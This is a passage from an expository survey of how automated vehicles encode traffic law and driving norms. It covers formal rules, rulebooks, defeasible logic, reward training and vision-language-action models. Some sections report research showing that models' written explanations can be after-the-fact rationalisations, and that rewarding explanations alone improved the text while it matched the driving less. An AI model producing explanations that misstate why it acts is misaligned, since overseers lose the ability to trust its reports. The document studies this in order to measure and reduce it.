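G( *L* ∧ *A* ∧ ¬O₍₀,₃₎( *C* ∧ P¬*C* ) ⇒ *D* )

G means "at every moment", O₍₀,₃₎ "at some moment in the last three seconds" and P "at the moment just before". The symbols ∧, ¬ and ⇒ mean "and", "not" and "if … then". The inner part, *C* ∧ P¬*C*, is true at the moment a cut-in begins. The rule requires a safe gap whenever another vehicle is ahead in the same lane and did not start cutting in during the last three seconds. If a van cuts in five metres ahead, the driver behind does not violate the rule for the first three seconds. If the gap is still too short after that, the driver violates the rule, even though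 the van caused the short gap.

The second step lets lawyers check the plain-language version without reading the logic. Maierhofer and colleagues think that traffic law is vague partly because courts have to decide cases with little evidence. An automated vehicle records the scene around it, so people can check whether it followed a precise rule.

They tested their rules on more than 2,500 vehicles, nearly all from drone recordings of German motorways. Of these vehicles, 62.9 per cent kept a safe distance, 77.9 per cent kept to the speed limit and 94.9 per cent avoided unnecessary braking, but only 36.6 per cent obeyed every rule tested. Each recording lasts only several seconds, so the share obeying every rule would presumably be lower over a whole journey.

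The formal rule is lenient for two cars at the same speed. The Munich group assumed a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and almost equally strong brakes, which at 20 m/s gives a safe gap of about 7 metres, compared with 43 metres in the RSS example. The required gap grows quickly when a driver is catching up with someone slower. A car doing 120 km/h behind a lorry doing 80 needs about 42 metres, so some of the offenders may have been about to pull out and overtake. Software that treated common behaviour as the standard would accept many of these gaps, even though they violate the written rule.

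The figures of 7 and 43 metres also show how much "precise" rules can differ. The researchers had to choose numbers for many other terms. They define traffic as congested if at least three vehicles ahead in the lane are travelling at 10 km/h or less, and a speed as "slightly higher" if the difference is less than 20 km/h. Lawyers can dispute these values, which they could hardly do if the values were scattered through a neural network.

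Junctions show the limits of the method so far. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff give each approach to a junction a priority number. A driver going straight ahead on a priority road usually has 5, while a driver has 3 at an unsigned approach, 2 at a give-way sign and 1 at a stop sign. The software compares these numbers to determine who goes first. But the formal rules leave out pedestrians, cyclists and signals from police officers, and they assume a clear view of the junction, so they cannot handle the officer at the crash scene or most of the encounters that sociologists filmed.

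Writing rules formally can also expose faults in the rules themselves. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes running several formal rules side by side to find those that conflict. Formal rules can also be used to check vehicles. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports tests of 20 automated driving systems in cars fitted with a compliance monitor. The cars drove on real roads while their software also received virtual traffic. The two main failures were misunderstanding right of way and violating road markings. Because the 15 scenarios were meant to provoke violations, the results identify weaknesses but not how often they matter in ordinary driving.

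### Choosing which rule to break

A delivery van has stopped in a narrow street and blocks most of the lane. Drivers must not cross the solid line to the left. An automated vehicle behind the van can wait, squeeze past inside the lane, or cross the line and leave plenty of room. Overtaking a cyclist on such a road presents a similar choice.

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues describe a method for such cases that they used at the self-driving company nuTonomy. Each rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a violation score, where zero means full compliance and higher numbers mean worse violations. A rulebook is a set of these rules with an order of priority. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it scores worse, it scores better on some more important rule.

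Suppose the vehicle should pass at least one metre from the van. There is no oncoming traffic. Squeezing past would leave a gap of 40 centimetres, and the wider path would take the vehicle 80 centimetres over the line.

| Rule | Wait | Squeeze past | Cross the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not collide | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Do not stay blocked | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep one metre clear (shortfall in metres) | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
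| Do not cross the line (metres over) | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

With the rules in this order, the options don't differ on collisions, the first rule. The second rule eliminates waiting and the third eliminates squeezing past, so the vehicle crosses the line. If the last two rules change places, it squeezes past. If the rule against staying blocked becomes the least important, it waits for the van driver to come back. An oncoming car would give crossing the line a collision score and rule it out under any of these orders. Censi and colleagues got corresponding results when they planned paths round a stationary vehicle. The car crossed the lane boundary when clearance came first, but stayed in its lane and passed closer when lane keeping came first.

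A strict ranking never lets saved time make up for even a slightly worse score on a more important rule, whereas planners that add up penalties let a large enough time saving outweigh any norm. This strictness is reassuring when the more important rule protects people, but it can also produce absurd results. If keeping clearance ranks above not crossing the line, a clearance shortfall of one centimetre would be enough to send the vehicle across. Engineers can avoid this by giving two rules the same rank and combining their scores with weights, but they then have to choose the weights. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) continues work on the general approach.

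The ranking can matter far more in an unavoidable collision than it does behind a van. In one of nuTonomy's tests, the car is travelling at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and it cannot stop in time. If all collisions count equally, the car swerves into the opposite lane, where the longer path gives it more room to brake and so reduces the speed of impact. If collisions for which the car would be at fault count as worse, it stays in its lane and hits the vehicle that is coming the wrong way. The second ranking avoids blame but results in a faster impact, so a company's lawyers might prefer it even though the people in the cars might not.

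Censi and colleagues conclude that priorities involving safety and liability should come from regulation after an informed public debate, not from engineers. Their software had about 15 rules, and they estimated that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including not scaring farm animals, would take about 200. Regulators may also reject a company's ranking, as when Tesla had to recall software that let cars roll slowly through stop signs.

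A rulebook has one clear advantage over a bare forecast: people can criticise both the violation it records and the reason for accepting it. When the vehicle crosses the line, the score of 0.8 stays on record as a violation, and the ranking shows why it was accepted. But the law often makes an exception to a rule, so that a driver who departs from it has done nothing wrong, rather than the lesser of two wrongs.

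### Prakken's objection

In 2017, Henry Prakken, a Dutch researcher in artificial intelligence and law, examined his country's traffic law and found many exceptions, and terms that take judgement to apply. Drivers must keep right "as much as possible", which has to mean as far as is reasonable in the traffic. At a yellow light, they must stop unless they are too close to do so reasonably. A general provision forbids any behaviour that causes danger or impedes traffic, and it can override more specific rules.

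Police in California once stopped a Google car that was doing 24 mph on a road with a 35 mph limit, with a queue behind it. Google had limited its cars to 25 mph on such roads for safety, but Californian law forbids driving so slowly that it blocks the normal and reasonable movement of traffic. The Munich group's motorway rules count a vehicle as impeding traffic only if it is at least 15 m/s slower than it could be. The Google car was about 5 m/s below the limit, so a threshold chosen for motorways would have missed the problem on this road.

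Liability law requires even more judgement. Dutch courts expect motorists to anticipate many mistakes by pedestrians and cyclists, and how many depends on the place. One court, for example, considered it not unusual for cyclists in a city the size of Amsterdam to ride without lights at night. A programmer could add this fact to the software, but would need a way to know which other facts a court might consider relevant.

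Exceptions are the easier part of the problem. In ordinary logic, a conclusion that follows from some facts still follows when one adds more facts. Defeasible logic drops this requirement, so a rule supports its conclusion only until a stronger rule defeats it. Three Dutch rules, somewhat simplified, show how this works:

- A: On a public road, drivers must keep to the right-hand lane.
- B: In a motorway traffic jam, they need not.
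- C: If an authorised officer gives an instruction, drivers must follow it.

B defeats A because it is more specific, and C defeats both because officers' instructions take priority by law. With these priorities, nobody has to list every combination of circumstances in advance. On an open motorway, only A applies and the vehicle must keep right. When a jam forms, that duty no longer applies, so a vehicle in the left-hand lane commits no violation. If an officer then waves it to the right, it must move over.

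*Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) describes a system by Bhuiyan that represents the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia, in a defeasible logic of obligations and permissions. Bhuiyan simulated overtaking scenarios and had experts interpret them to check whether the system correctly identified when overtaking was safe.

Defeasible logic can resolve a conflict between rules only if someone has specified which rule takes priority. Dutch law once had one set of rules about giving way at junctions and another for special manoeuvres, such as pulling out or reversing, with no clear order between them. The Supreme Court gave priority to the rules on special manoeuvres in 2002. A system written before that decision could have identified the conflict but not resolved it. Defeasible logic also cannot account for an exception that nobody has thought of, or determine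 whether a particular way of driving "impedes" traffic.

The vehicle must also recognise the facts that a rule mentions. Dutch drivers must not cut through a motorised funeral procession, and a formal version of this rule is useless to a vehicle that detects only a line of slow black cars. Collins would probably say that only a member of the society holding a funeral can recognise it as one. A less demanding view is that a vehicle can learn to recognise most funerals from examples, but then the written rule depends on a learned component that nobody can inspect as they can inspect the rule.

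Prakken regards traffic law as fairly precise compared with other law, and notes that it hardly ever refers to a driver's state of mind. A vehicle can therefore obey most of it without having intentions. He also thinks that engineers need a formal version of the law even if the vehicle learns to drive from examples, because they have to check its driving against something. For vague terms such as "danger", he suggests that governments, companies and perhaps insurers agree on standards for how vehicles should behave. These standards need not capture the term's full meaning, as long as vehicles that follow them comply with the law.

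The RSS standard replaces "reasonable care" with numbers, so the people who set the numbers make the judgement instead of the driver on the road. This works well for following distance, which depends on the same few quantities every time, but less well for unlit cyclists in Amsterdam, where what is reasonable depends on local habits that the people setting the standard may not know.

### Training a model with the Highway Code

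Explicit rules can also shape a learned driver. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, reported an experiment with parts of the United Kingdom's Highway Code. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes in camera images and text and produces driving actions, often with a written explanation. The researchers first trained a small one to imitate an automated "expert" driver, using about 20,000 images from the CARLA simulator. Then they trained it further with rewards for obeying three rules:

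- Rule 125: adapt your speed to the road, the weather and other road users.
- Rule 126: leave enough distance to stop safely.
- Rule H: give way to pedestrians and cyclists in certain situations, such as at zebra crossings.

A second, larger network turns each image into true-or-false statements, such as "the road is wet". A logic program uses these to work out which rules apply and what they require. It sets the safe speed at the lowest of the limits suggested by the road layout, other road users, the weather and visibility. The driving model proposes four slightly different actions for each scene. The program projects each action a short way into the future and gives it +1 for every applicable rule it satisfies and −1 for every one it breaks. The reward is the average of these scores plus a small bonus for compliance, minus a penalty for departing from what the expert did.

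On about 3,600 test images, the best version passed 97.6 per cent of the rule checks, up from 92.9 per cent after training by imitation alone. The scores for individual rules are more informative, and range from −1 if the rule was broken every time it applied to +1 if it was always obeyed.

| Rule | After imitation | After training with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Safe speed | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Following distance | 0.75 | 0.80 |
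| Road-user priority | −1.00 | 1.00 |

After imitation training, the model never slowed down in scenes where it had to give way. On icy roads it drove at a safe speed only 43.6 per cent of the time, and training with rules raised this to 100 per cent. Dagda and colleagues attribute the icy-road failures to the expert it imitated, which did not always follow the rules either. The written rules supplied a standard that the demonstrations lacked. But the expert was a simple program that followed a route and reacted to red lights and obstacles, so the experiment does not show that imitating human drivers would fail as badly.

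Following distance hardly improved. The researchers think this is because the right gap changes constantly with the other car's speed and the conditions, whereas giving way requires one recognisable response.

The researchers repeated the training, leaving one rule out of the reward each time, to find out what each rule contributed. Without Rule H, priority violations rose from 0 to 6.1 per cent, which they take as evidence that each rule mainly teaches the behaviour it describes. However, priority violations also rose to 5.4 per cent without the speed rule and to 4.4 per cent without the distance rule, even though Rule H was still in the reward. Yielding to pedestrians therefore seems to depend on the whole set of rewards, perhaps because all three rules encourage the model to slow down. The best version did brake more and accelerate less than the others. The reward did not encourage progress,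 and no rule prohibited impeding traffic, so a model trained this way could end up driving like the Google car that the police stopped.

The priority check also tests only whether a vehicle begins to slow down when it should, which is narrower than giving way. A vehicle that slowed for people at a crossing and then set off just as they stepped out would pass the check when it slowed, although it would have misled them. The same logic program supplied the rewards and scored the test, using another network's description of each scene. If that network failed to detect a pedestrian, the program would not count a failure to yield to them. The tests used recorded scenes, so the model never had to deal with the consequences of its own driving.

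After training, the model drives without using the logic program. An engineer can read the rules used to train it, but cannot find the rule about zebra crossings in the network itself. Someone therefore has to keep the separate checker running to know whether the vehicle is obeying that rule.

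## Learning norms from human driving and from language

In the Highway Code experiment, written rules corrected a model that had copied a poor driver. Many engineers would rather train the model on better drivers. They think it can learn most norms of the road from recordings of people driving, and others from what people write about driving. Engineers would then not have to codify human values, which Tesla's AI chief found very difficult.

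### Copying drivers and inferring what they value

Imitation learning trains a model on recordings of human driving, so engineers do not have to define good driving in advance. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the model receives what the driver could see and proposes an action, and an algorithm adjusts the model to bring that action closer to the driver's. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, count "region-specific driving habits" among the things that make real recordings valuable.

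Suppose a company trains a model in a city where drivers going straight routinely wait a moment when the light turns green, so that the oncoming car at the front of the queue can turn left across the junction. Otherwise that car might hold up everyone behind it until the light changed. A cloned model can learn this custom from recorded driving without anyone writing a rule for it. If 80 of 100 recorded drivers wait, the model will also wait about 80 per cent of the time, or always if it picks the most common action.

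Copying has well-known weaknesses. Small errors take the car into situations that no recorded driver was in, where the model has nothing to copy and makes further errors. The model can also learn to rely on the wrong cue. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), which presents an openly published driving model, lists the "copycat problem" as a key challenge. A network that receives the car's recent motion can score well just by continuing it. At the green light, such a model might wait only because it was already standing still. This would look courteous, but the model would also wait when there was nobody to let through.

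Inverse reinforcement learning, which Sadigh and colleagues used to model drivers' preferences, looks for the reward that observed drivers seem to pursue. Suppose that waiting costs a driver 2 seconds and saves the left-turner 20. Count each second of the driver's own time as one point and each second of the other driver's time as *w* points. Waiting then scores 20*w* − 2 compared with driving on. A common assumption is that people choose the better option more often the greater its advantage:

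P(wait) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(20*w* − 2)))

A value of about 0.17 for *w* gives the observed 80 per cent, so these drivers behave as if a second of a stranger's time were worth about a sixth of a second of their own. With the same value, the predicted share of drivers who wait is 24 per cent if the left-turner would save only 5 seconds and 99 per cent if the left-turner would save 40.

Local drivers may have a custom of letting exactly one car go, however much time that saves. A reward based only on time would predict that they let a second car go too if that saved as much time. Engineers could add a feature for being first in the queue, but they would have to know about the custom first.

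### A custom or a common fault

Suppose 80 of 100 drivers in the same city roll through a certain stop sign. A cloned model will roll through it too, and inverse reinforcement learning will infer that drivers place little value on a full stop. Neither method can distinguish this habit from the left-turn custom, because both work only from what drivers did. Yet residents might think it is good manners to let the left-turner go but wrong to roll through the stop sign, even if they excuse themselves for it while resenting other drivers who do it.

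The law does not clearly distinguish the two habits either. A driver going straight may give up priority, but someone who turns left assuming that others will wait is probably committing an offence, just like someone who rolls through the stop sign. A custom that suits drivers can also endanger other people. The driver turning left hurries across a side street where pedestrians, who never agreed to the custom, may have just started to walk.

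People tend to reveal the expectations behind a social norm when somebody breaks the pattern. If a driver going straight refuses to wait, the driver turning left may honk or shake his head. But a driver may also honk at someone ahead who makes a full stop at a stop sign, out of impatience rather than a belief that stopping was wrong. To tell disapproval from impatience, a learner would need to know what people say about such incidents, which a record of movements does not contain.

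In practice, people often make the distinction before training begins. Xu and colleagues explain that labels mark which behaviour a system should learn and which it should avoid. Deleting all illegal driving will remove the rolling stops and probably also the left-turners who rely on the custom, while keeping whatever is common will keep both. The choice of data therefore partly determines the norm the system learns, and outsiders may be unable to inspect that choice. KE:SAI points out that NVIDIA published the weights of its Alpamayo 1 model, but not the training recipe or the 80,000 hours of driving used to train it.

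### From images to words to movement

Vision-language-action models, like the small one that Dagda and colleagues trained with the Highway Code, combine recordings with a second source, human language. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, describe their main parts. A typical model works in four steps:

1. It takes in camera images, the car's own speed and recent motion, and often an instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection". Some models also use lidar.
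2. A large network that has already learned from images and text, called the backbone, combines these inputs in one internal representation.
3. The backbone writes a description of the scene or a reason for the next manoeuvre. Some models skip this step.
4. An action head produces the driving action. It may write the action as text, calculate steering and braking values, choose among candidate paths or generate a new path.

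Engineers usually start with a model that has general knowledge, then train it on driving recordings, some of which include explanations. Many finish with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several outputs for a scene and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Hu and colleagues call the resulting model more "human-aligned" than a network that goes straight from images to actions, because it can follow instructions and give reasons.

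Waymo's published research on this approach includes EMMA, a model that handles scene understanding and trajectory generation together, as Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *GRAVA*.

### Alpamayo-R1 and its "Chain of Causation"

The chipmaker NVIDIA describes one such model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). The tested version receives images from two front cameras and the car's recent motion. It writes a short explanation, for example that it is nudging right to avoid construction barriers, and then plans about six seconds of movement. A smaller network called the action expert generates the path by starting from random values and refining them in a few steps. This network can use both the explanation and the backbone's processed images, so the path could in principle depend on the images alone.

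One cycle takes 99 milliseconds, including 70 to generate roughly 40 tokens (words or parts of words). Speed is still a concern for developers. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) addresses how to fit such models into a car's computer.

The model learned to explain itself from a collection of 700,000 labelled video segments. NVIDIA's researchers had found that explanations in earlier collections were often vague, or cited events that had not happened yet when the driver acted. They call their own labels a "Chain of Causation". Human annotators produce a label as follows:

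1. They start from a chosen moment, typically half a second before the car begins to react to something.
2. They watch the two seconds before that moment and list what might matter, such as a stopped car or a stop sign.
3. They watch the next six seconds and discard the clip if the driving was illegal or unsafe.
4. They pick the driver's first decision from a fixed list of seven choices about speed and eight about steering.
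5. They write an explanation that links the decision to causes already on their list.

Another annotator checked each label, and experienced auditors reviewed 10 to 20 per cent. People verified only about a tenth of the data. Models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest, also with access to the following six seconds.

The scheme includes some norms. "Yield" means giving someone priority, and one category covers pedestrians who want to cross but hold back, either because the car has the right of way or because they are choosing to let it pass. A label like that would have given the car beside the waving family the information it needed.

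In other ways, the scheme favours causes over norms. Annotators should name the most immediate cause, so they would label a car third in the queue at a red light as stopping for the car ahead, not for the light. The paper also lists "due to traffic rules" among superficial explanations, which is reasonable because the phrase does not identify a rule. But a driver who lets the left-turner go would presumably get a label such as "yield to the oncoming car turning left", which would be equally accurate if the driver was following a custom, doing a favour or wrong about who had priority. Nobody asked the driver, so annotators have to infer the reason, partly from what the driver did next.

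The model first learns to produce trajectories, then to imitate both the labels and the recorded driving. The third stage is reinforcement learning. Another AI model rewards the first model's explanation with a grade from 0 to 5, based on the label. Software sorts the planned path into simple movements, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and gives one point if they match the manoeuvre in the explanation. Further rewards favour paths that are smooth, free of collisions and close to what the human driver did. NVIDIA tested the effect of these rewards on a small version of the model with 500 million parameters.

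| Training | Grade for explanation | Explanation matches path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| With reward for explanation | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| With rewards for explanation and match | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| With safety reward as well | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the explanation improved the text but made it match the path less well. Readers would have become more confident in the model while its explanations became a poorer guide to its driving. Rewarding the match fixed this, at least by the measure used as the reward. A score of 0.85 means that the text usually describes the same manoeuvre as the one in the path. If the explanation is that the car is slowing for a pedestrian, the check can confirm that the car is slowing but not that the pedestrian is the reason.

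Learning to explain also seemed to improve the driving. On difficult recorded scenes, the best of six planned paths was on average 0.87 metres from the human driver's, compared with 0.99 metres for a model trained without explanations. In 75 simulated scenarios, the car left the drivable area in 11 per cent of cases, down from 17 per cent. However, a large language model does not seem necessary to do well in that simulator. KE:SAI's camera-only network has just 68 million parameters and trained in under a day, yet it outperformed Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 there.

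NVIDIA continued with the approach in August 2026, when it released Alpamayo 2 Super for commercial use. The model outputs a "driving intention" as well as a path and a chain of reasoning, according to the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 (*英伟达发布Alpamayo 2 Super自动驾驶模型，开放商业授权助推Robotaxi规模化部署*).

### Language as a source of shared meanings

The best argument for using language is that it contains people's judgements about driving as well as descriptions of it. People explain local customs to newcomers, complain about drivers who cut in, and argue in court about who had priority. A model trained on such texts can learn to some extent which conduct people call considerate, rude or careless. It might therefore distinguish the left-turn custom from the rolling stop even if both are equally common, because people defend the left-turn custom but make excuses for the rolling stop. Text could thus provide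 evidence of the beliefs that Bicchieri places at the centre of social norms.

Language could also do much of what Pesch says meanings do for drivers, including helping them handle new situations. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, give the example of a fallen tree that blocks the lane. A model with general knowledge can work out that the next lane is clear and that the dashed line allows the car to cross into it, even if no recorded driver ever met a fallen tree. Collins held that only humans can know the unspoken conventions of traffic, but he also compared them to the conventions of language, which machines have since learned to follow very well.

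Some driving customs may be so ordinary that nobody writes about them, and what people write about one city may be wrong for another. Training a model to drive can also damage abilities it already had. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on what was causing a car's behaviour in street scenes and what would have happened if, for example, a green light had been red. Driving models scored between 2 and 34 percentage points lower than general-purpose models with the same language backbone. The researchers attribute the variation in this gap to how developers trained the models for driving, so some of the damage may be avoidable.

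### Whether the written reason produces the action

A model may write a correct explanation without using it to drive. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA survey of 171 papers, treats after-the-fact rationalisation as the core risk of models that describe a scene before acting. Alpamayo-R1 produces its explanation before its path, but this order does not mean that the explanation causes the path, since the model could derive each independently from the same images.

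One can test this by changing the explanation while keeping the images the same. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) replaced statements such as "nudge left" with "nudge right" and measured how far the planned path moved. They subtracted the effect of a paraphrase and compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras. In Alpamayo-1.5, a later version with reinforcement learning, changing the stated decision moved the path about 19 per cent as far as blanking the cameras did. In another model, ORION, changing the decision had no more effect than a paraphrase.

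Another test compared the models' unedited explanations with their paths. When Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it was going left or right, its path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes. For a version of Alpamayo-R1 without reinforcement learning, the figure was 59 of 121. Both rates are close to the 50% expected by chance. The test may understate how often the explanations match the paths, because it considers only where each path ends. A car that moves right to pass a parked truck may be back in the middle of the lane by then, or the road may bend left.

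In 187 of 202 scenes, a third model, AutoVLA, ended up on the side it had stated. But rewriting its stated decision moved its path only about 8 per cent as far as blanking the cameras did, while deleting the text moved it 19 per cent as far. The path therefore depended less on the text's content than on whether there was any text. The explanations could still match the driving if both had the same cause, as when a navigation instruction to turn left produces both the word "left" and the turn.

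It can be good for a model to ignore a planted falsehood. If a car's cameras show a truck on the right, the car should not steer into it because of a false sentence. But if the images override the sentence, an investigator cannot treat the sentence as the reason for the steering.

Foutter and colleagues distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. They had an annotator compare Alpamayo's explanations before and after reinforcement learning in 200 scenes. The path often improved even when the explanation stayed much the same or got worse. They then trained a model by rewarding explanations whose steps were consistent with the scene, each other and the action. This model responded 1.6 times as much as a leading model to artificially edited scenes of rare situations. They acknowledge that a model could pass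 every consistency check and still choose its action in a way its explanation doesn't describe.

GRAVA provides better evidence that written reasoning can affect driving. Its explanations link each relevant object to a box in the image, a distance and a state of motion. In one example, the explanation says that the car must slow down because a vehicle is stopped 15 metres ahead in its lane, and that it must take care to the side because another vehicle is in the next lane. It ends with the decision to keep the lane and decelerate. The network that writes the explanation then selects whether to stop, crawl, curve or cruise and sets the details. A fixed formula turns this choice into a path, so no separate learned planner can override it.

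When Liu and colleagues replaced explanations that had led to poor driving with ones that had led to good driving, without changing the scene, the average driving score rose from 0.44 to 0.82. On their own benchmark of rare situations, such as blocked lanes, the full system scored 90.1 out of 100. A version that only identified the relevant objects scored 85.5, and one that produced actions without reasoning scored 74.8.

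The swap shows that the text as a whole influences the action. However, the text ends with the decision, so the action might depend only on "keep the lane and decelerate" and not on the sentence about the stopped vehicle. A more demanding test would be to change only the stated distance, say from 15 metres to 50, and see whether the car brakes later.

GRAVA's training explanations also start from what a human driver did. Software builds them by working backwards from the recorded path to the objects and interactions that account for it. If the driver rolled through a stop sign because the road was clear, the explanation would presumably include the clear road as the reason. A model could learn to roll through stop signs when the road is clear and accurately report that reason, but nothing in the recording would show that the reason is not good enough.

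## Tests of whether driving models respond to reasons

Suppose an automated vehicle slows near a crossing and reports that it is slowing for a pedestrian. To find out whether the pedestrian was really its reason, a tester has to change the scene. If the pedestrian walks away, the car should drive on. It should also drive on if a statue replaces the pedestrian, because a statue isn't going to cross. And it should drive on if the pedestrian waves it through, because the pedestrian is still there but is no longer a reason to wait.

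A model responds to a reason if, when the reason changes, its driving changes in the direction the reason supports, and if its driving stays the same when only irrelevant details change. Testers need some agreement on which considerations count as reasons. Researchers at Delft University of Technology began by asking people who work on automated vehicles.

### What experts want the car to consider

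For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts, twelve from universities and six from industry, in fields including motion planning, human factors, ethics and law. The researchers first asked what a car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre, and sorted the answers into 13 kinds of reason. These include safety, traffic law, efficiency, comfort, fairness, courtesy, local custom and emissions. A few apply only to cars with a human driver, such as giving enough warning before handing back control.

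The experts then watched a video in which an automated car taking a passenger to an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist riding at half the car's speed. The opposite lane is empty, but the car is not allowed to cross the solid double yellow lines to enter it.

Some experts distinguished a prediction of what the car will do from a normative expectation of what it should do. Those who predicted that it would stay behind the cyclist mostly cited the law and safety. Several others expected the person in the car to take control and overtake. Only one expert, who works on the legal side of automated driving, said the car should stay behind. Others argued that it should overtake even if that broke the rule, because following a cyclist for a long time can make them uncomfortable and holding up traffic also creates risks.

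Safety therefore counted on both sides. The law was also less clear than the yellow lines suggest. One expert pointed out that drivers in the United Kingdom may overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 mph. On that view, a driver who crosses the line to pass one does nothing wrong. Prakken similarly found many exceptions in Dutch traffic law.

Suryana and colleagues conclude that safety should always come first. They say the car should obey the law by default, but may break it when this is safe and obeying it would defeat something more important. The evidence for this standard is fairly thin. The interviewers asked experts what would happen next, so views about what should happen came only from those who volunteered them. The paper cites six who argued for overtaking. Cyclists and police officers might have answered differently from these experts.

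### Putting the reasons in the prompt

In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) used the cyclist scene to test three general-purpose OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. Each model received an image from a driving simulator and a written description. The cyclist was 10 metres ahead, riding at 13 km/h, and the car had been following for 24 seconds. The model had to choose whether to stay behind or overtake, and explain its choice.

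In some conditions, the prompt also contained the 13 kinds of reason from the interviews, written as a policy. Under this policy, the model should avoid physical harm above all and weigh the other considerations against each other. The policy did not include which option the experts preferred. Some prompts also included instructions to reason step by step, or to compare the benefits and risks of both options. Because the answers vary from run to run, the researchers ran each condition 30 times. The table gives the number of runs in which the model chose to overtake.

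| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasons | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Reasons, step by step | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| Reasons, comparing both options | 30 | 25 | 11 |

Without the reasons, no model ever overtook, even when the prompt told it to think step by step.

The researchers then gave GPT-4.1 the reasons and told it to compare both options. Every scene now included an oncoming car. They varied the time to collision with that car, whether another vehicle was behind, whether the passenger was in a hurry, how long the automated vehicle had followed the cyclist, and whether the explanation could be any length or only a few sentences. This gave 120 combinations and 3,600 decisions.

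A logistic regression estimated how much each circumstance multiplied the odds of overtaking, *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of overtaking. In the baseline case, with the shortest times, nobody behind, no hurry and no limit on the explanation, the model had an estimated 12.4 per cent probability of overtaking, or odds of 0.142. Lengthening the time to collision from 1.7 to 8.5 seconds multiplied the odds by 20.4, to about 2.9, which is a probability of 74 per cent.

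| Change from the baseline | Odds ratio | Probability of overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision of 8.5 seconds, not 1.7 | 20.4 | 74.3% |
| Vehicle behind | 3.8 | 34.9% |
| Passenger in a hurry | 0.42 | 5.6% |
| Following for 24 seconds, not 12 | 0.95 | 11.9% |
| Explanation of only a few sentences | 0.015 | 0.2% |

The model responded sensibly to the size of the gap. Its response to the hurried passenger surprised the researchers, who had included the hurry as a reason to overtake. The model may have treated the hurry as pressure that it should resist, which would be a reasonable way to drive. The time spent following the cyclist had no statistically significant effect, although a longer wait is worse for both the passenger and the cyclist.

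### What the cyclist experiment shows

The first comparison shows that adding the policy changed the decision, since the rest of the prompt stayed the same. Suryana and colleagues say they do not claim that the reasons caused the decisions. This is too cautious about the policy as a whole but right about the individual reasons, because all 13 always appeared together and the experiment cannot show which of them mattered. The policy also treated legality as one consideration to weigh against others, which comes close to giving permission to break the rule. A single sentence allowing the car to cross the line when safe might have had the same effect, but the researchers did not test this.

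The experimenters also supplied the reasons themselves, so the tests can show that a model uses reasons it is given, but not that it would identify them without help.

Some of the smaller comparisons are hard to explain as responses to reasons. When GPT-4.1 compared both options with no limit on the length of its answer, it overtook in 77 per cent of runs with no other vehicles around and in 93 per cent with an oncoming car 8.5 seconds away, although an oncoming car is a reason against overtaking. The difference is only five runs in 30, which could be chance, and when the model reasoned step by step, the oncoming car lowered the rate from 50 to 30 per cent. A vehicle behind lowered the rate from 77 to 40 per cent when the opposite lane was empty, but raised the odds of overtaking in the larger experiment, where there was always an oncoming car.

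The effect of limiting explanations to a few sentences depended on the traffic, which the odds ratio of 0.015 does not show. Under this limit, the model overtook in 97 per cent of runs on an empty road but almost never when another vehicle was present. It never overtook when there was an oncoming car. When the opposite lane was empty but a vehicle was behind, it overtook in 3 per cent of runs, down from 40 per cent without the limit. The larger experiment had an oncoming car in every scene, so it could not measure how often the model overtook on an empty road.

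The researchers preferred the prompt that compares both options partly because of the 93 per cent result, which they describe as strong alignment with expert judgement. But the experts had been looking at an empty lane, so their interviews do not show that they would have overtaken with an 8.5-second gap. That gap may well have been safe, as people overtake cyclists with much less time to spare.

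The long explanations were also too slow to use while driving. They took 16 to 20 seconds to generate, about twice the longest time to collision in the experiment, while short ones took 4 to 6 seconds. The researchers used short explanations when they connected the model to a simulated car. The car overtook when the road was empty and stayed behind when another car was coming.

All of these results come from one kind of scene. Running the same prompt thirty times measures how consistent a model is in that scene, but even 3,600 decisions about one cyclist reveal little about other roads. The models date from 2025 and come from one developer. The researchers left out GPT-5.2, which was already available, because of cost and limited access. More importantly, none of the three models plans a car's path, though later studies tested models that do.

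### Changing the explanation

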